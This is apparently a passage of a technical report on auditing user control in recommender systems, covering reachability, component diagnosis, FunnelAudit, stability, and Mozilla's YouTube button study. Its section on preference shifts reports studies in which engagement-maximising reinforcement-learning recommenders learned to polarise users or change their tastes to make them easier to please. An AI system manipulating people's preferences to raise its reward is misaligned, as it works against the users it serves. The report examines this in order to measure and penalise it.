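Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test on MovieLens 1M, in which users could change their ratings from the last five rounds. At a sharpness of 0.8, most lifts were only slightly above 1 and the best were around 10. At a sharpness of 5, several were around 1,000. They write in their introduction that randomness harms reachability, but in their conclusion that randomness increases it. Their lift measurements support the claim in the introduction. But a lift of 1,000 is possible only if the film's initial probability was 0.1% or less, so the lifts alone don't show how many films became likely.

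### Who could discover what

Using LibFM, a sharpness of 2 and the next ten items, Curmei and colleagues also compared discovery when users take no special action with the best they could achieve. In the film and news data, the best case was much higher. However, the threshold for discovery was the probability of an item being chosen at random, so many of the films that counted as discoveries could still be very unlikely to appear.

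People with longer histories tended to have higher best-case discovery for films, but there was little or no such relationship for news and music. The rank correlation between history length and best-case discovery was 0.53 for films, 0.11 for news and −0.09 for music, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and about 0 means they are unrelated. The data therefore don't support a general rule that experienced users have an advantage.

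Exposure showed a clearer pattern. Without any special action by users, films with higher average ratings were much more likely to appear, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.50 for best-case exposure. The correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.44 in the news data and from 0.67 to 0.15 in the music data. Under this model, users could do a lot to make less popular items appear, although the music and news figures depend on ratings that would take thousands of plays or clicks to produce.

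## Finding which component limits control

When an item fails the audit, the platform needs to know which part of the recommender to change. An auditor can find out by holding two parts fixed, changing the third and recomputing the item's maximum reachability. If the item now passes, the part that changed was limiting it.

### Changing one part at a time

The auditor keeps the users, action set, target items and pass mark the same throughout, so that only the changed part can explain a difference. It makes sense to start with the selection policy, which is the cheapest part to change:

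1. Compute every target item's maximum reachability in the recommender as it stands.
2. Try other selection policies, such as a range of sharpness settings, and recompute.
3. Restore the policy, try another update rule, such as a larger step size, and recompute.
4. Restore the update rule, substitute another scorer and recompute.

With only four items in the example, a pass mark of 5% would be too easy, so suppose the mark is 50%. The table shows three cases that fail, and the best chance the user can achieve after a change to the update rule or the policy:

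| Item | Step size | Sharpness | Best chance now | With another update rule | With another policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 25.2% | at most 27.9%, for any user factor | at most 27.9%, at sharpness 0.38 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 19.9% | 86.1%, at step size 0.5 | at most 25.9%, at sharpness 0.22 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 33.7% | 44.5%, at step size 1 | 86.1%, at sharpness 1 |

The scorer limits C, because even an update rule that could move the user's factor anywhere on the map would leave C's chance below 28%. Moving C's factor from (0.8, 0.8) to (1.5, 1.5), outside the triangle formed by the other three items, raises C's best chance to 61%.

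In the second case the update rule limits the user's control over B. A rating of 5 for E doesn't move the user far enough to put B ahead of A, and changing the policy's sharpness can't fix that. In the third case the user can raise B's score to 5, against 2.8 for C and 2 for A, but the policy is so close to random that B's chance is still only 0.34. A larger step size helps a little by spreading the scores out, but a sharper policy helps much more.

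The auditor should recompute every target item after a change, because helping one item can harm another. With C at (1.5, 1.5), a step size of 0.5 and a sharpness of 1, C outscores B whatever rating the user gives E. B's best chance drops from 86.1% to 43%, so B now fails.

A large enough change to the scorer can make almost any item pass. For example, making B's factor several times longer would also solve the second case. To keep the diagnosis useful, an auditor should attribute the failure to the scorer only when no user factor would let the item pass, as with C. If some user factor would work but the permitted actions can't produce it, the update rule or the action set is at fault.

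### Replacing the model

Curmei and colleagues made comparisons of this kind on MovieLens, varying the sharpness and also replacing LibFM, a matrix factorization model, with KNN, a neighbourhood model. The two models were almost equally accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.716 stars for LibFM and 0.756 for KNN. But users had more influence over their recommendations with LibFM, as measured by average lift. With KNN, a film's best chance of being recommended stayed closely tied to its initial chance.

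This comparison can't separate the effect of the scorer from that of the update rule, because KNN has no user factor and replacing LibFM with it changes both. LibFM's results also depend on the step size of 0.1 that Curmei and colleagues assumed, and KNN has no equivalent setting. To isolate the update rule, an auditor could keep LibFM's item factors and replace the gradient step with least squares.

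Zhou and colleagues compared five recommenders on MovieLens 1M by having simulated users look for target films. After 20 rounds, 26 simulated users that followed the researchers' steering method had found 3.7% of the targets with NARM, a neural network that reads click sequences, and 27.4% with BGE, a model that turns text into factors.

Most of the difference between NARM and BGE has little to do with deliberate steering. BGE appears to give users seven times as much control, but 26 simulated users that acted at random found 23.4% of the targets with BGE and 2.9% with NARM. An auditor who compares models should include users who aren't trying to steer, for the same reason that lift compares an item's best chance with its usual one.

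### Changing what users can rate

Changing the action set, which is separate from the recommender, can show whether the model is unresponsive or the interface is offering the wrong items to rate. Curmei and colleagues compared history edits, future edits and Next K for both models.

With LibFM, the type of action made little difference to the average lift. Results for rating the next K items varied more between users, probably because each user gets a different set of items to rate. With KNN, the type of action mattered a great deal. History edits gave users the most influence, future edits gave them less, and rating the next K items had almost no effect.

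Both KNN results follow from how the model averages ratings. Suppose a film has four equally similar neighbours, all rated 2 by the user, so the film's predicted rating is 2. Changing two of those ratings to 5 raises the prediction to 3.5. If the user instead gives a 5 to two new films that are just as similar, the prediction rises only to 3, because all four 2s still count in the average. Next K does worse because the films KNN would show next are so alike that rating them affects few others.

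Letting users rate more items improved reachability at every sharpness setting, especially the high ones. In the example, with a step size of 0.1, letting the user rate three items like E instead of one raises B's best chance from 19.9% to 57.5% at a sharpness of 1, and from 1.7% to 96.5% at a sharpness of 4. The gain is larger at the higher sharpness because the extra ratings put B ahead of A, and a sharp policy strongly favors the top-scoring item.

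### Popular films and experienced users

The same comparison of models can show whether users are able to overcome a recommender's tendency to favour popular items. Curmei and colleagues ranked films by average rating and by exposure, then measured how closely the two orders matched. Users could rate the next ten films, and the sharpness was 2. The rank correlations were:

| | LibFM | KNN |
|---|---|---|
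| Users take no special action | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Best case | 0.57 | 0.94 |

(The paper's appendix puts the LibFM figures slightly lower, at 0.83 and 0.50.)

With KNN, highly rated films keep their advantage even if every user takes the best possible action for every film, so users' behaviour can't be the cause. Curmei and colleagues call this bias unavoidable. With LibFM, the correlation falls substantially when users take those best actions, so the bias seen in practice depends partly on what users do.

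But the KNN bias is unavoidable only for this action set. The appendix shows little or no correlation between a film's popularity and its best-case exposure when users can edit ten random ratings from their history. The bias therefore comes from combining KNN with an interface that lets users react only to the items shown next. An auditor who calls a bias unavoidable should name the action set.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If users could double every film's chance of appearing, the order of the films would stay the same and so would the correlation. The result also depends on how popularity is measured. When Curmei and colleagues used the number of ratings instead of the average rating, they saw no clear bias. The two measures have a correlation of only 0.35 in the film data.

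The findings on experience are weaker. When users took no special action, the correlation between the number of films they had rated and their discovery was 0.48 with LibFM and 0.21 with KNN. In the best case it was 0.53 with LibFM but −0.03 with KNN, so the relationship depends on the model as well as the data. Curmei and colleagues found no trend by the gender of film viewers or music artists.

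### When two parts limit the same item

Changing one part at a time can miss the cause when two parts limit the same item. Suppose the step size and the sharpness in the example are both 0.1. B's best chance is then 25.6%, and the possible changes have these effects:

| | Sharpness 0.1 | Sharpness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.1 | 25.6% | 19.9% |
| Step size 0.5 | 33.7% | 86.1% |

Neither change alone raises B's chance to 50%, and sharpening the policy alone seems to do harm. Together, the two changes raise B's chance to 86.1%. A sharper policy favours whichever item scores higher, so it helps B only once the user can raise B's score above A's. With two versions of each of the three parts, there are only eight combinations, so an auditor can test them all.

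Larger systems have similar interactions. In *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021) simulated recommenders in which several fast models each nominate an item and a slower ranker chooses among the nominees. They divided the system's losses into those that arise because no model nominated the best item and those that arise because the ranker did not choose the best nominee.

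Most of the loss came from the nominations when there were few nominators and from the ranker when there were many. Whether the ranker is the weakest part of a system can therefore depend on the number of nominators. Having many nominators can make up for poor ones. For example, if one item in ten is a good choice, ten nominators picking at random from separate pools will include at least one good item about 65% of the time.

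Hron and colleagues measured recommendation quality, not user control, but an auditor can use the same division between shortlisting and ranking. The auditor first checks whether any permitted action gets the target item onto the shortlist. If none does, the ranker can't be the only obstacle. If some do, the auditor checks whether any of those actions also gets the item onto the screen.

Fairness audits have the same difficulty. In *From Models to Systems*, Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) describe a job site that predicts clicks and applications with separate models, then adds the predictions together with the same weights for every user. If one group prefers jobs that sound attractive and another prefers jobs that fit their background, the weights can favour the larger group even when both models are equally accurate for both groups. Hsu and colleagues also point out that audits tend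 to overlook retrieval, which a separate team may run. In an audit of control, the equivalent mistake would be to find that a model responds well to "Not interested" without checking whether its prediction has enough weight to change the ranking.

### Several retrieval routes

A large platform may have far more than three parts to test, because it often builds its shortlist from several sources. X, for example, uses Thunder to retrieve posts from followed accounts and Phoenix to retrieve posts from other accounts. Engineers call this multi-route or multi-channel retrieval. One route might supply the most popular items, another items similar to those the user has liked, and a third the items with the highest dot products.

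Passing everything on would overload the ranker, so the system limits how much each route contributes, commonly by giving each one a quota. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how to set these quotas in *Unleashing the Potential of Multi-Channel Fusion in Retrieval for Personalized Recommendations*. They built nine routes that each retrieved 200 items per user, and most pairs of routes had few items in common.

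A further test used eight random sets of quotas and left each route's own results unchanged. Recall, the share of relevant items that reached the shortlist, varied by up to 79.7% on one dataset and 86.7% on another. The quotas can therefore keep an item from the user even when every route works well.

Switching off one route at a time can miss a route's effect on recommendations when another route supplies some of the same items. Suppose one route in the example supplies A and B, another supplies A and D, and a third supplies only C. Under top-1 selection, the user at (1, 0) sees A. If the auditor switches off either of the first two routes, the other still supplies A, so the recommendation doesn't change and both routes seem irrelevant. If the auditor switches off both, the user sees C instead.

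C can rank first here, even though it lies inside the convex hull, because the items that outscore it are no longer on the shortlist. The hull test is therefore conclusive only if an item is always ranked against the same other items.

Switching off a route can also change what the other routes contribute. Suppose three routes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and share 200 places, so their quotas are 100, 60 and 40. If the first route is switched off, the system divides its places between the other two, whose quotas rise to 120 and 80. Items that were too low on those two lists can now reach the ranker. An auditor who only deletes the first route's items from the old shortlist, without recalculating the quotas, would miss these new items, and the test would not match how the system behaves with the route off.

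### How FunnelAudit works

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for handling both problems. The method explains why a particular item did or didn't appear in one user's top ten.

The auditor starts by writing an audit contract, which Li and colleagues call an accountability contract. It records the user's request, the item, and whether the item appeared. It also lists the parts under examination, who is responsible for each, and the one change the auditor may make to each part. The auditor may switch off a route, and may bypass the quota rule so that everything the routes retrieve is passed on. The contract also states which later stages to run again after each change. The auditor writes all this down first because auditors who settle these points differently can reach different conclusions about the same recommendation.

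Next, the program tries every combination of permitted changes. For each one, it recomputes every later stage the changes could affect, using the same trained models. Nine routes give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and adding the quota rule gives 1,024.

The program then looks for combinations in which a part makes the difference. The idea comes from Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote decides the result. But if five of the voters had chosen the opponent, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote would have been decisive. The five changed votes are a contingency, meaning a set of other changes that leaves the outcome as it was but makes the part in question decisive. If N is the size of the smallest contingency, the part's degree of responsibility is

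1 / (N + 1)

Each of the 11 voters therefore has a degree of 1/6. In the example where the step size and sharpness are both 0.1, raising the step size to 0.5 leaves B below 50% but makes the sharpness decisive. Raising the sharpness instead also leaves B below 50% but makes the step size decisive, so the update rule and the selection policy each have a degree of 1/2.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a MovieLens user whose top ten didn't include *Mary Poppins*. They built the system themselves, copying the nine routes from Huang and colleagues. It merges the nine lists by giving each film a score:

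score = Σ weight of route / (60 + film's position in that route's list)

A neural ranker called SASRec orders the 200 films with the highest scores and shows the first ten. Seven of the nine routes retrieved *Mary Poppins*, but the ranker put it 15th.

The auditor wants to know whether SimpleX-I2I, a route that finds items similar to those in the user's history, helped keep *Mary Poppins* out of the top ten. SimpleX-I2I didn't retrieve the film, and switching off that route alone leaves the film in 15th place. Switching off three other routes, UserKNN, BPR and LightGCN-I2I, also leaves the film out of the top ten. But switching off all four routes moves the film up to sixth.

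SimpleX-I2I raised the scores of competing films. With the other three routes off, this was enough to keep *Mary Poppins* out of the 200 films that reach the ranker. When SimpleX-I2I is also off, *Mary Poppins* reaches the ranker and competes with fewer of the films that the ranker scores highly. The smallest contingency contains three routes, so SimpleX-I2I has a degree of responsibility of 1/4.

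### What switching off single routes misses

Li and colleagues applied the method to 258,809 cases, each pairing a user with an item that the user later rated highly, reviewed or bought. The data came from MovieLens 1M, Amazon beauty products and an online shop. They tested three ways of building the shortlist: passing on everything, using quotas, and using the position-based score. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of dataset and method:

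| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases with at least one responsible part | 4.24–16.24% |
| Responsible pairs that needed a contingency | 92.55–99.64% |
| Responsible pairs found by changing one part alone | 0.36–7.45% |

A responsible pair is a case paired with one part, either a route or the quota rule, that has some responsibility for the outcome. Changing one part at a time missed nearly all of these pairs. Trying 128 random contingencies for each pair found roughly 71% to 94% of them, depending on the setting and on whether the item had appeared. Random combinations may therefore be a practical substitute when there are too many parts to test exhaustively, since 30 parts have more than a billion combinations.

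The results are exact for the systems Li and colleagues built, and a separately written program reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes checked. But the definition of responsibility is generous. The average degree ranged from 0.15 to 0.27, and a degree of 0.2 means that four other parts have to change before changing this one has an effect. A platform is unlikely to switch off half its routes to get one film into a list. The figures are good evidence that an auditor can't dismiss a route just because removing it alone has no effect, but much weaker evidence that changing the route would be worthwhile.

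Of the items missing from the top ten, 89.80% to 97.56% stayed missing whichever combination of routes the auditor switched off. Switching off routes can remove an item's competitors, but it can't add an item that no route retrieves or raise the score the ranker gives an item.

The way the system merges the lists also affects which routes are responsible. In at least 97.6% of cases, any two of the three merging methods agreed on whether an item appeared. But for items that both methods left out, 21% to 54% of the routes responsible under either method were responsible under only one. An auditor who gets the final recommendations right but assumes the wrong merging rule could therefore blame the wrong routes.

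As Li and colleagues tested it, FunnelAudit audits only routes and quotas. It reruns the ranker after each change but never changes the ranker itself, so it can't assign the ranker any responsibility. It also keeps the user's history fixed, so the result for *Mary Poppins* shows why the film was missing, but not whether the user could have raised it five places by rating a few more films.

To audit control, the auditor would have to define the outcome in the contract as whether any permitted action gets the item onto the screen. The auditor would then search for the user's best action under every combination of routes, which takes far more computation. To reduce the computation, the auditor can first find the items that users can't reach in the live system and test combinations only for those.

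## Control over several rounds and against other users' actions

The tests so far let one user act for a single round while everyone else does nothing. In practice, users come back day after day and other people's ratings keep changing the same model, and either can change an audit's result.

### What a single round hides

With a step size of 0.1, a rating of 5 for E lifts B's score from 0 to 1.0. A still scores 2, so a one-round test under top-1 reports that B is out of reach. But suppose the user can rate another item with E's factor in each round. A second 5 takes B to 1.9, and a third takes it to 2.71, which puts B first. After k rounds, B's score is

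10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

Each rating adds less than the one before, because the model already predicts a higher rating, so the error is smaller. If the system processed all three ratings together, B would reach 3, because the system would compare each rating with the original prediction. The auditor therefore needs to know how often the platform updates its scores.

A one-round test can also overstate control, because it gives the user E to rate even if the feed would not show it. Suppose the user can rate only what the feed shows, and each letter stands for a large group of items with the same factor, so that the feed can keep showing new ones. Top-1 selection shows an item like A. Rating it leaves B's score at 0 and A's above 0, so the next item is like A again, and the user never gets an item like B, however many rounds the test allows.

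Under a softmax policy, the feed may show an item like B, which the user can rate to make B more likely. At β = 1, the chance of seeing such an item is 9.1%, and rating it 5 raises B's chance in the next round to 37.2%. Averaged over everything the feed might show first, B's chance in the next round is 16% under the best plan, compared with 19.9% in the one-round test that supplied E.

### Future and past reachability

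Sharma and colleagues define two measures for longer periods, using a general method for causal audits. The auditor chooses an intervention, an outcome and a way of turning the outcome into a number. The auditor can measure the effect of exposure by changing the recommendations and recording people's ratings, or measure conformity by changing other people's ratings and recording one person's. To measure control, the auditor changes a user's reactions and records what the system recommends.

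Future-k reachability looks ahead over k rounds:

max over plans f₁, …, fₖ of E[P(the system shows item i after round k)]

Each f is a rule that gives a rating for any item the feed might show in that round. The user can choose the ratings but not the items, which depend on the recommender and on the user's earlier ratings. The expectation E averages over the sequences of items that might appear.

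Past-k reachability is the highest chance an item could have had of being recommended today if the user had rated the last k items they saw differently. An auditor with a copy of the system can compute this counterfactual by changing those ratings and retraining the recommender with everything else unchanged. It can't be tested directly on a live platform because the platform's past can't be rerun.

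The two measures help decide who is responsible for a narrow feed. Sharma and colleagues don't count a feed of nearly all cat videos as a violation of the user's agency if the user could have made it more varied by rating those videos badly in the past. But if the user becomes interested in dogs and engages with dog videos, and the feed still shows only cats, the system is denying them control.

Measures of diversity can't distinguish between these cases. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, gives the example of an academic who has a narrow feed by choice, because they use Twitter only for work and follow only other researchers.

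The veteran from the least-squares example passes the past test and fails the future one. The veteran gave a 0 to nine items like E. If three of those ratings had been 5s, the veteran's factor would now be (1, 1.5) and B would rank first, so the current feed reflects the veteran's own ratings. But if the veteran's taste changes and top-1 offers only items like A, no future rating will move B into first place.

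Passing the past test is weak evidence in the system's favour, because the test allows any ratings, including dishonest ones. If a cat lover could have got dog videos only by giving bad ratings to cat videos they enjoyed, the narrow feed would still count as the user's fault under the test. An auditor can reduce this problem by limiting how far the edited ratings can differ from the real ones. Failing the test is more informative, because it means no set of ratings for those items would have helped.

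The number of rounds should match how quickly the platform responds. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) ran automated accounts that watched far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos of the switch, whether the account had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts that had watched 120. A five-round test would have missed most of this change.

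The gradient rule in the example also makes a long habit harder to reverse. After three ratings of 5 for items like E, three ratings of 0 put A back on top, but after ten 5s it takes twelve 0s.

### Influence from other users

Stability concerns the effect of one person's actions on someone else's recommendations. Sharma and colleagues measure its opposite, instability:

max over the other person's ratings of d(your chances afterwards, your chances before)

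The function d measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The experiments use the Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), where pᵢ and qᵢ are item i's probabilities before and after the other person acts. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets have no item in common. As with reachability, there is a future version, in which the other person rates whatever the feed shows them, and a past version, in which they change old ratings.

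Other people's ratings affect a user's recommendations through the item factors. Suppose B's factor, (0, 2), is the best fit to two ratings, a 2 from someone at (0, 1) and a 0 from someone at (1, 0). If the second person changes the 0 to a 5, B's factor becomes (5, 2). B's score for the example user, who is also at (1, 0), rises from 0 to 5, and under softmax with β = 1 its chance of being selected rises from 9.1% to 93.7%. If 100 people at (1, 0) had rated B 0 and one of them switched to 5, B's score for the example user would rise only to 0.05.

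| People at (1, 0) who rated B | Instability at β = 0 | At β = 1 | Under top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |

Akpinar and colleagues give two reasons why such influence is a flaw in a recommender. If a stranger's data drastically changes your recommendations, the change follows no consistent criterion, so the system doesn't respect your autonomy. Instability also lets a small group manipulate what everyone else sees by interacting heavily with the content it wants to promote. They add that stability doesn't indicate whether that content is good.

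Some influence from other users is unavoidable, and much of it is useful, because a recommender of this kind predicts one person's taste from other people's ratings. A fixed list that ignored everybody would be perfectly stable but give nobody any control, so an auditor should report stability only alongside reachability. The choice of distance also matters. Akpinar and colleagues point out that replacing a Husky video with one of another sled dog is a smaller change than replacing it with a political video, but a distance based only on probabilities treats the two changes alike.

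The one-person version also understates the threat from organised groups. Akpinar and colleagues' original definition lets the auditor change several people's data at once, up to a chosen limit, which is closer to an attack with many fake accounts.

### Searching for the best plan

In a matrix factorization model with fixed item factors and a softmax policy, computing past reachability is a convex problem, like the one-round version, so the auditor can find the true maximum.

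A different shortcut works for past instability. Sharma and colleagues hold the user factors fixed, refit the item factors, and state that the largest change occurs when each edited rating is at the top or bottom of the scale. With five ratings, an auditor needs to check only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Their proof wrongly assumes that softmax is convex, but the conclusion is still correct. Changing one item's rating changes only that item's score, which moves the other user's probabilities along a straight line, so their distance from the starting probabilities is greatest at one end of the line. The same argument applies to each rating in turn.

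Future reachability has no such guarantee. A plan needs a rating for every film in every round, or 18,530 ratings for five rounds and 3,706 films. To keep the search manageable, Sharma and colleagues used top-1 to select the film in each round. Under top-1, a tiny change in a rating almost never changes which film comes next, so the gradient is calculated as if the sequence of films were fixed. This means the search can't choose a rating in order to bring up a more useful film to rate, although this is much of the control that several rounds add. The results are therefore lower limits on future reachability.

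An auditor who can only submit queries can use the nudging search described earlier, which estimates the gradient from differences:

gradient ≈ [P(θ + εz) − P(θ − εz)] / 2ε × z

Here θ is the list of ratings, z is a random list of nudges and ε sets their size. The paper's printed formula takes the absolute value of the difference and omits the final z, so it loses the sign and direction of the change, and an auditor should use the version above instead. In the example, with a step size of 0.1 and β = 1, B's chance is 14.57% when E is rated 2.9 and 15.03% when E is rated 3.1. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives an increase of about 2.3 percentage points in B's chance for each extra point in E's rating.

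This is easy if the system returns probabilities. If it returns only the item it picked, the auditor needs roughly 48,000 draws at each rating to tell 14.57% from 15.03%, but fewer than 100 to see the difference between ratings of 0 and 5. Larger changes in the rating need far fewer draws but give a less precise result.

In Sharma and colleagues' tests, this search fell short of exact gradients for reachability but matched them for instability.

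### What happened on MovieLens 1M

Sharma and colleagues used a matrix factorization model with 100 dimensions and a recurrent network that computed a factor for each user and each film from its rating history. The main comparisons used horizons of one and five rounds.

With five rounds, users could raise films' chances further, but other users could also disturb their recommendations more. For past edits, neither effect could have become smaller, because someone who may change five old ratings may also change only the last one. The experiments are informative only about the size of the increases.

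Under matrix factorization, most pairs of users had an instability close to 0 or close to 1. The recurrent network, which gave users less control, was more stable and had no cluster near 1. Part of this difference may come from the update rule, because the matrix factorization model refitted item factors without the λ penalty. One rating could therefore greatly change the factor of a film with few ratings, as it did for B.

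Two smaller tests compared groups of films and groups of users. The 30 most-rated films had an average future lift of 1.37, against 1.18 for 30 moderately popular films, but the confidence intervals overlap (1.05–1.70 and 1.14–1.23). The 30 most active users caused an average instability of 0.30 in other people's recommendations, compared with 0.19 for moderately active users. This evidence is stronger because the intervals do not overlap, though the gap between them is small.

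The paper's conflicting statements about randomness concern stability as well as reachability:

| Where in the paper | Effect of more randomness on reachability | Effect of more randomness on stability |
|---|---|---|
| List of contributions | Lower | Higher |
| Conclusion | Higher | Lower |
| Measurements | Lower, measured as lift | Lower |

Neither statement matches both measurements. In the figures, a sharper policy improved both lift and stability. The paper describes a trade-off between reachability and stability, which appears in its comparison of models, where matrix factorization did better on one and the recurrent network on the other.

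Sharma and colleagues found that average instability fell as they raised the sharpness from 0.2 to 6. They explain that a fully deterministic policy concentrates on one item and is perfectly stable. This trend can't hold at every sharpness, because a completely random policy is also perfectly stable, so instability must rise with sharpness before it can fall. Top-1 is also stable only if the other person can't change which item comes first. When they can, as in the first row of the table for B, top-1 is the least stable policy.

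Top-1 chose the films in the future tests, so the experiments also couldn't show whether random recommendations help people by giving them new things to react to, as the softmax policy did for the example user.

### When recommendations change what people want

Every test in this report so far checks whether a user can get a fixed target, but not how the user came to want it. If a feed gradually leads someone to want what it already offers, they will easily get what they want, and an audit will show plenty of control.

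A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many rounds can increase engagement by making users' tastes easier to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed of political content and found that a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users early, because polarised users were easier to please later.

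Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed measuring such shifts before launch. Their method trains a model on past choices to predict how people's tastes would develop under a new recommender. It then judges the recommendations by three sets of tastes: those people end up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations, which the paper calls natural shifts. In a simulation, the total scores were:

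| Recommender | Tastes users end up with | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scores best on the usual measure and worst on the other two. The penalty greatly improved both of those scores but reduced engagement by nearly 30%. These results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, because the researchers designed the simulated users so that shifting their tastes would increase engagement. The method also requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, which nobody can check directly in real people.

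Choosing the baseline is harder still. Judging by initial tastes would penalise a system for helping someone discover jazz. Judging by natural shifts would allow some change but give no credit for improvements that only the recommender could bring about. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of deciding whose wishes count, including natural shifts. Each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

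In one of that paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present wishes, and each later one scores 100 by his new wishes. Over three or more rounds, a system that scores each round by Bob's wishes at the time does best by converting him. Making the system optimize only the next round would solve this case but not others. Clickbait, for example, scores well immediately but loses users' trust later, so ignoring later rounds strengthens the incentive to show it.

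People may also need recommendations to find out what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, a 2026 paper on preference discovery, models a consumer who learns her tastes from what a provider offers her. She learns the most when the provider offers goods one at a time, while other patterns can sustain a mistaken belief or prevent her from learning at all. An item can therefore be reachable but unwanted because the user has never tried anything like it.

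Evidence from real platforms is mixed. In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had accounts copy real people's YouTube histories and then either keep copying them or follow the recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than those that kept copying, especially when they had copied heavy consumers of far-right videos. The researchers conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch. But earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences, and an experiment that starts from existing histories can't rule this out.

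In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured changes in people directly, randomly assigning 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, but had no detectable effect on party loyalty. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on political attitudes.

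Part of the explanation may be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But if the explanation is right, a feed switch can work as described and still not restore the feed someone had before. An auditor can test for this by exposing simulated users to the recommender for a while, restoring their original tastes while keeping the accounts they followed along the way, and counting the rounds they need to recover their original recommendations.

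## Testing a live platform from outside

Most people who audit YouTube or TikTok can't see the scores, the factors or the settings, so they have to test the platform from outside. Some run sock puppets, which are accounts that follow a script. Others recruit volunteers and use a browser extension to record what the platform recommends to them.

These audits usually test whether people can get rid of unwanted recommendations, because buttons such as "Not interested" exist for that purpose. The logic is the same as for reachability, except that the auditor looks for actions that make the target items less likely to be recommended.

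### The procedure

1. Choose a topic and write down how to decide whether a video belongs to it. Check the rule by having several people label the same videos.
2. Build an interest. Have the accounts watch videos on the topic until it takes up clearly more of their recommendations than a new account would see.
3. Divide accounts with matching histories into groups. Each group uses a single control, such as "Not interested", whenever the topic appears. One further group keeps watching the topic, and another only refreshes the page.
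4. Run all the groups at the same time for the same number of recommendations, and compare the topic's share.
5. Stop using the control on some of the accounts and see whether the topic comes back.

The second step also checks that the accounts work. A platform may ignore activity from an account it suspects of being a bot, which would make every button seem useless. If watching videos changes the feed but pressing a button doesn't, the auditor can rule out that explanation.

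The groups have to be tested at the same time because recommendations change for reasons unrelated to the user. During an election, political videos may become more common in everyone's feed, and a before-and-after comparison would then make a working button look broken.

Randomness increases the number of recommendations an auditor needs. In the example, with a step size of 0.1 and a sharpness of 1, a rating of 5 for E raises B's chance from 9.1% to 19.9%. An auditor with the model can calculate this, but an outsider sees only one item per refresh. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 99% confidence level, the outsider needs about 240 refreshes with the rating and 240 without it. Under top-1, every refresh would show A with or without the rating, so the outsider could not detect the rise in B's score.

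### Mozilla's volunteers

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, ran one of the largest outside audits of YouTube. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) uses data from 22,722 volunteers who installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos.

The button's function was assigned at random. It could send YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" message, or a request to remove the video from the watch history. For a placebo group, it did nothing. This group shows what happens when people reject a video but YouTube receives no message. Some of them would have seen fewer such videos anyway, for instance because they stopped watching them.

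Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 of the volunteers rejected at least one video between December 2021 and June 2022, for a total of 30,314 rejected videos. If YouTube later recommended a video similar to one a person had rejected, the researchers counted it as a bad recommendation. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model estimated it for the rest of the 163 million pairs.

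| What the button sent | Bad recommendations | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The last column comes from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a web summary of the study, and compares each group with the placebo group. For "Don't recommend channel", for example, (39 − 22) / 39 is about 44%, which matches Mozilla's 43% apart from rounding. The rates in the middle column come from Tubefilter (2022), which describes the 39% as a share of participants, but Mozilla counted pairs of videos. The results cover only pairs that Mozilla calls "high-risk", so the 39% is not a share of everything YouTube recommended.

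The web summary also describes one person who removed a video about a grandmother's diet of cookie dough from their watch history. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending videos with similar titles, and it recommended the cookie dough video again.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the buttons had small effects for these volunteers. But volunteers in every group could still use YouTube's own buttons, which may have narrowed the differences between groups. Mozilla also acknowledges that one press needn't suppress a whole subject, and that volunteers' later viewing may have justified some of the recommendations it counted as bad.

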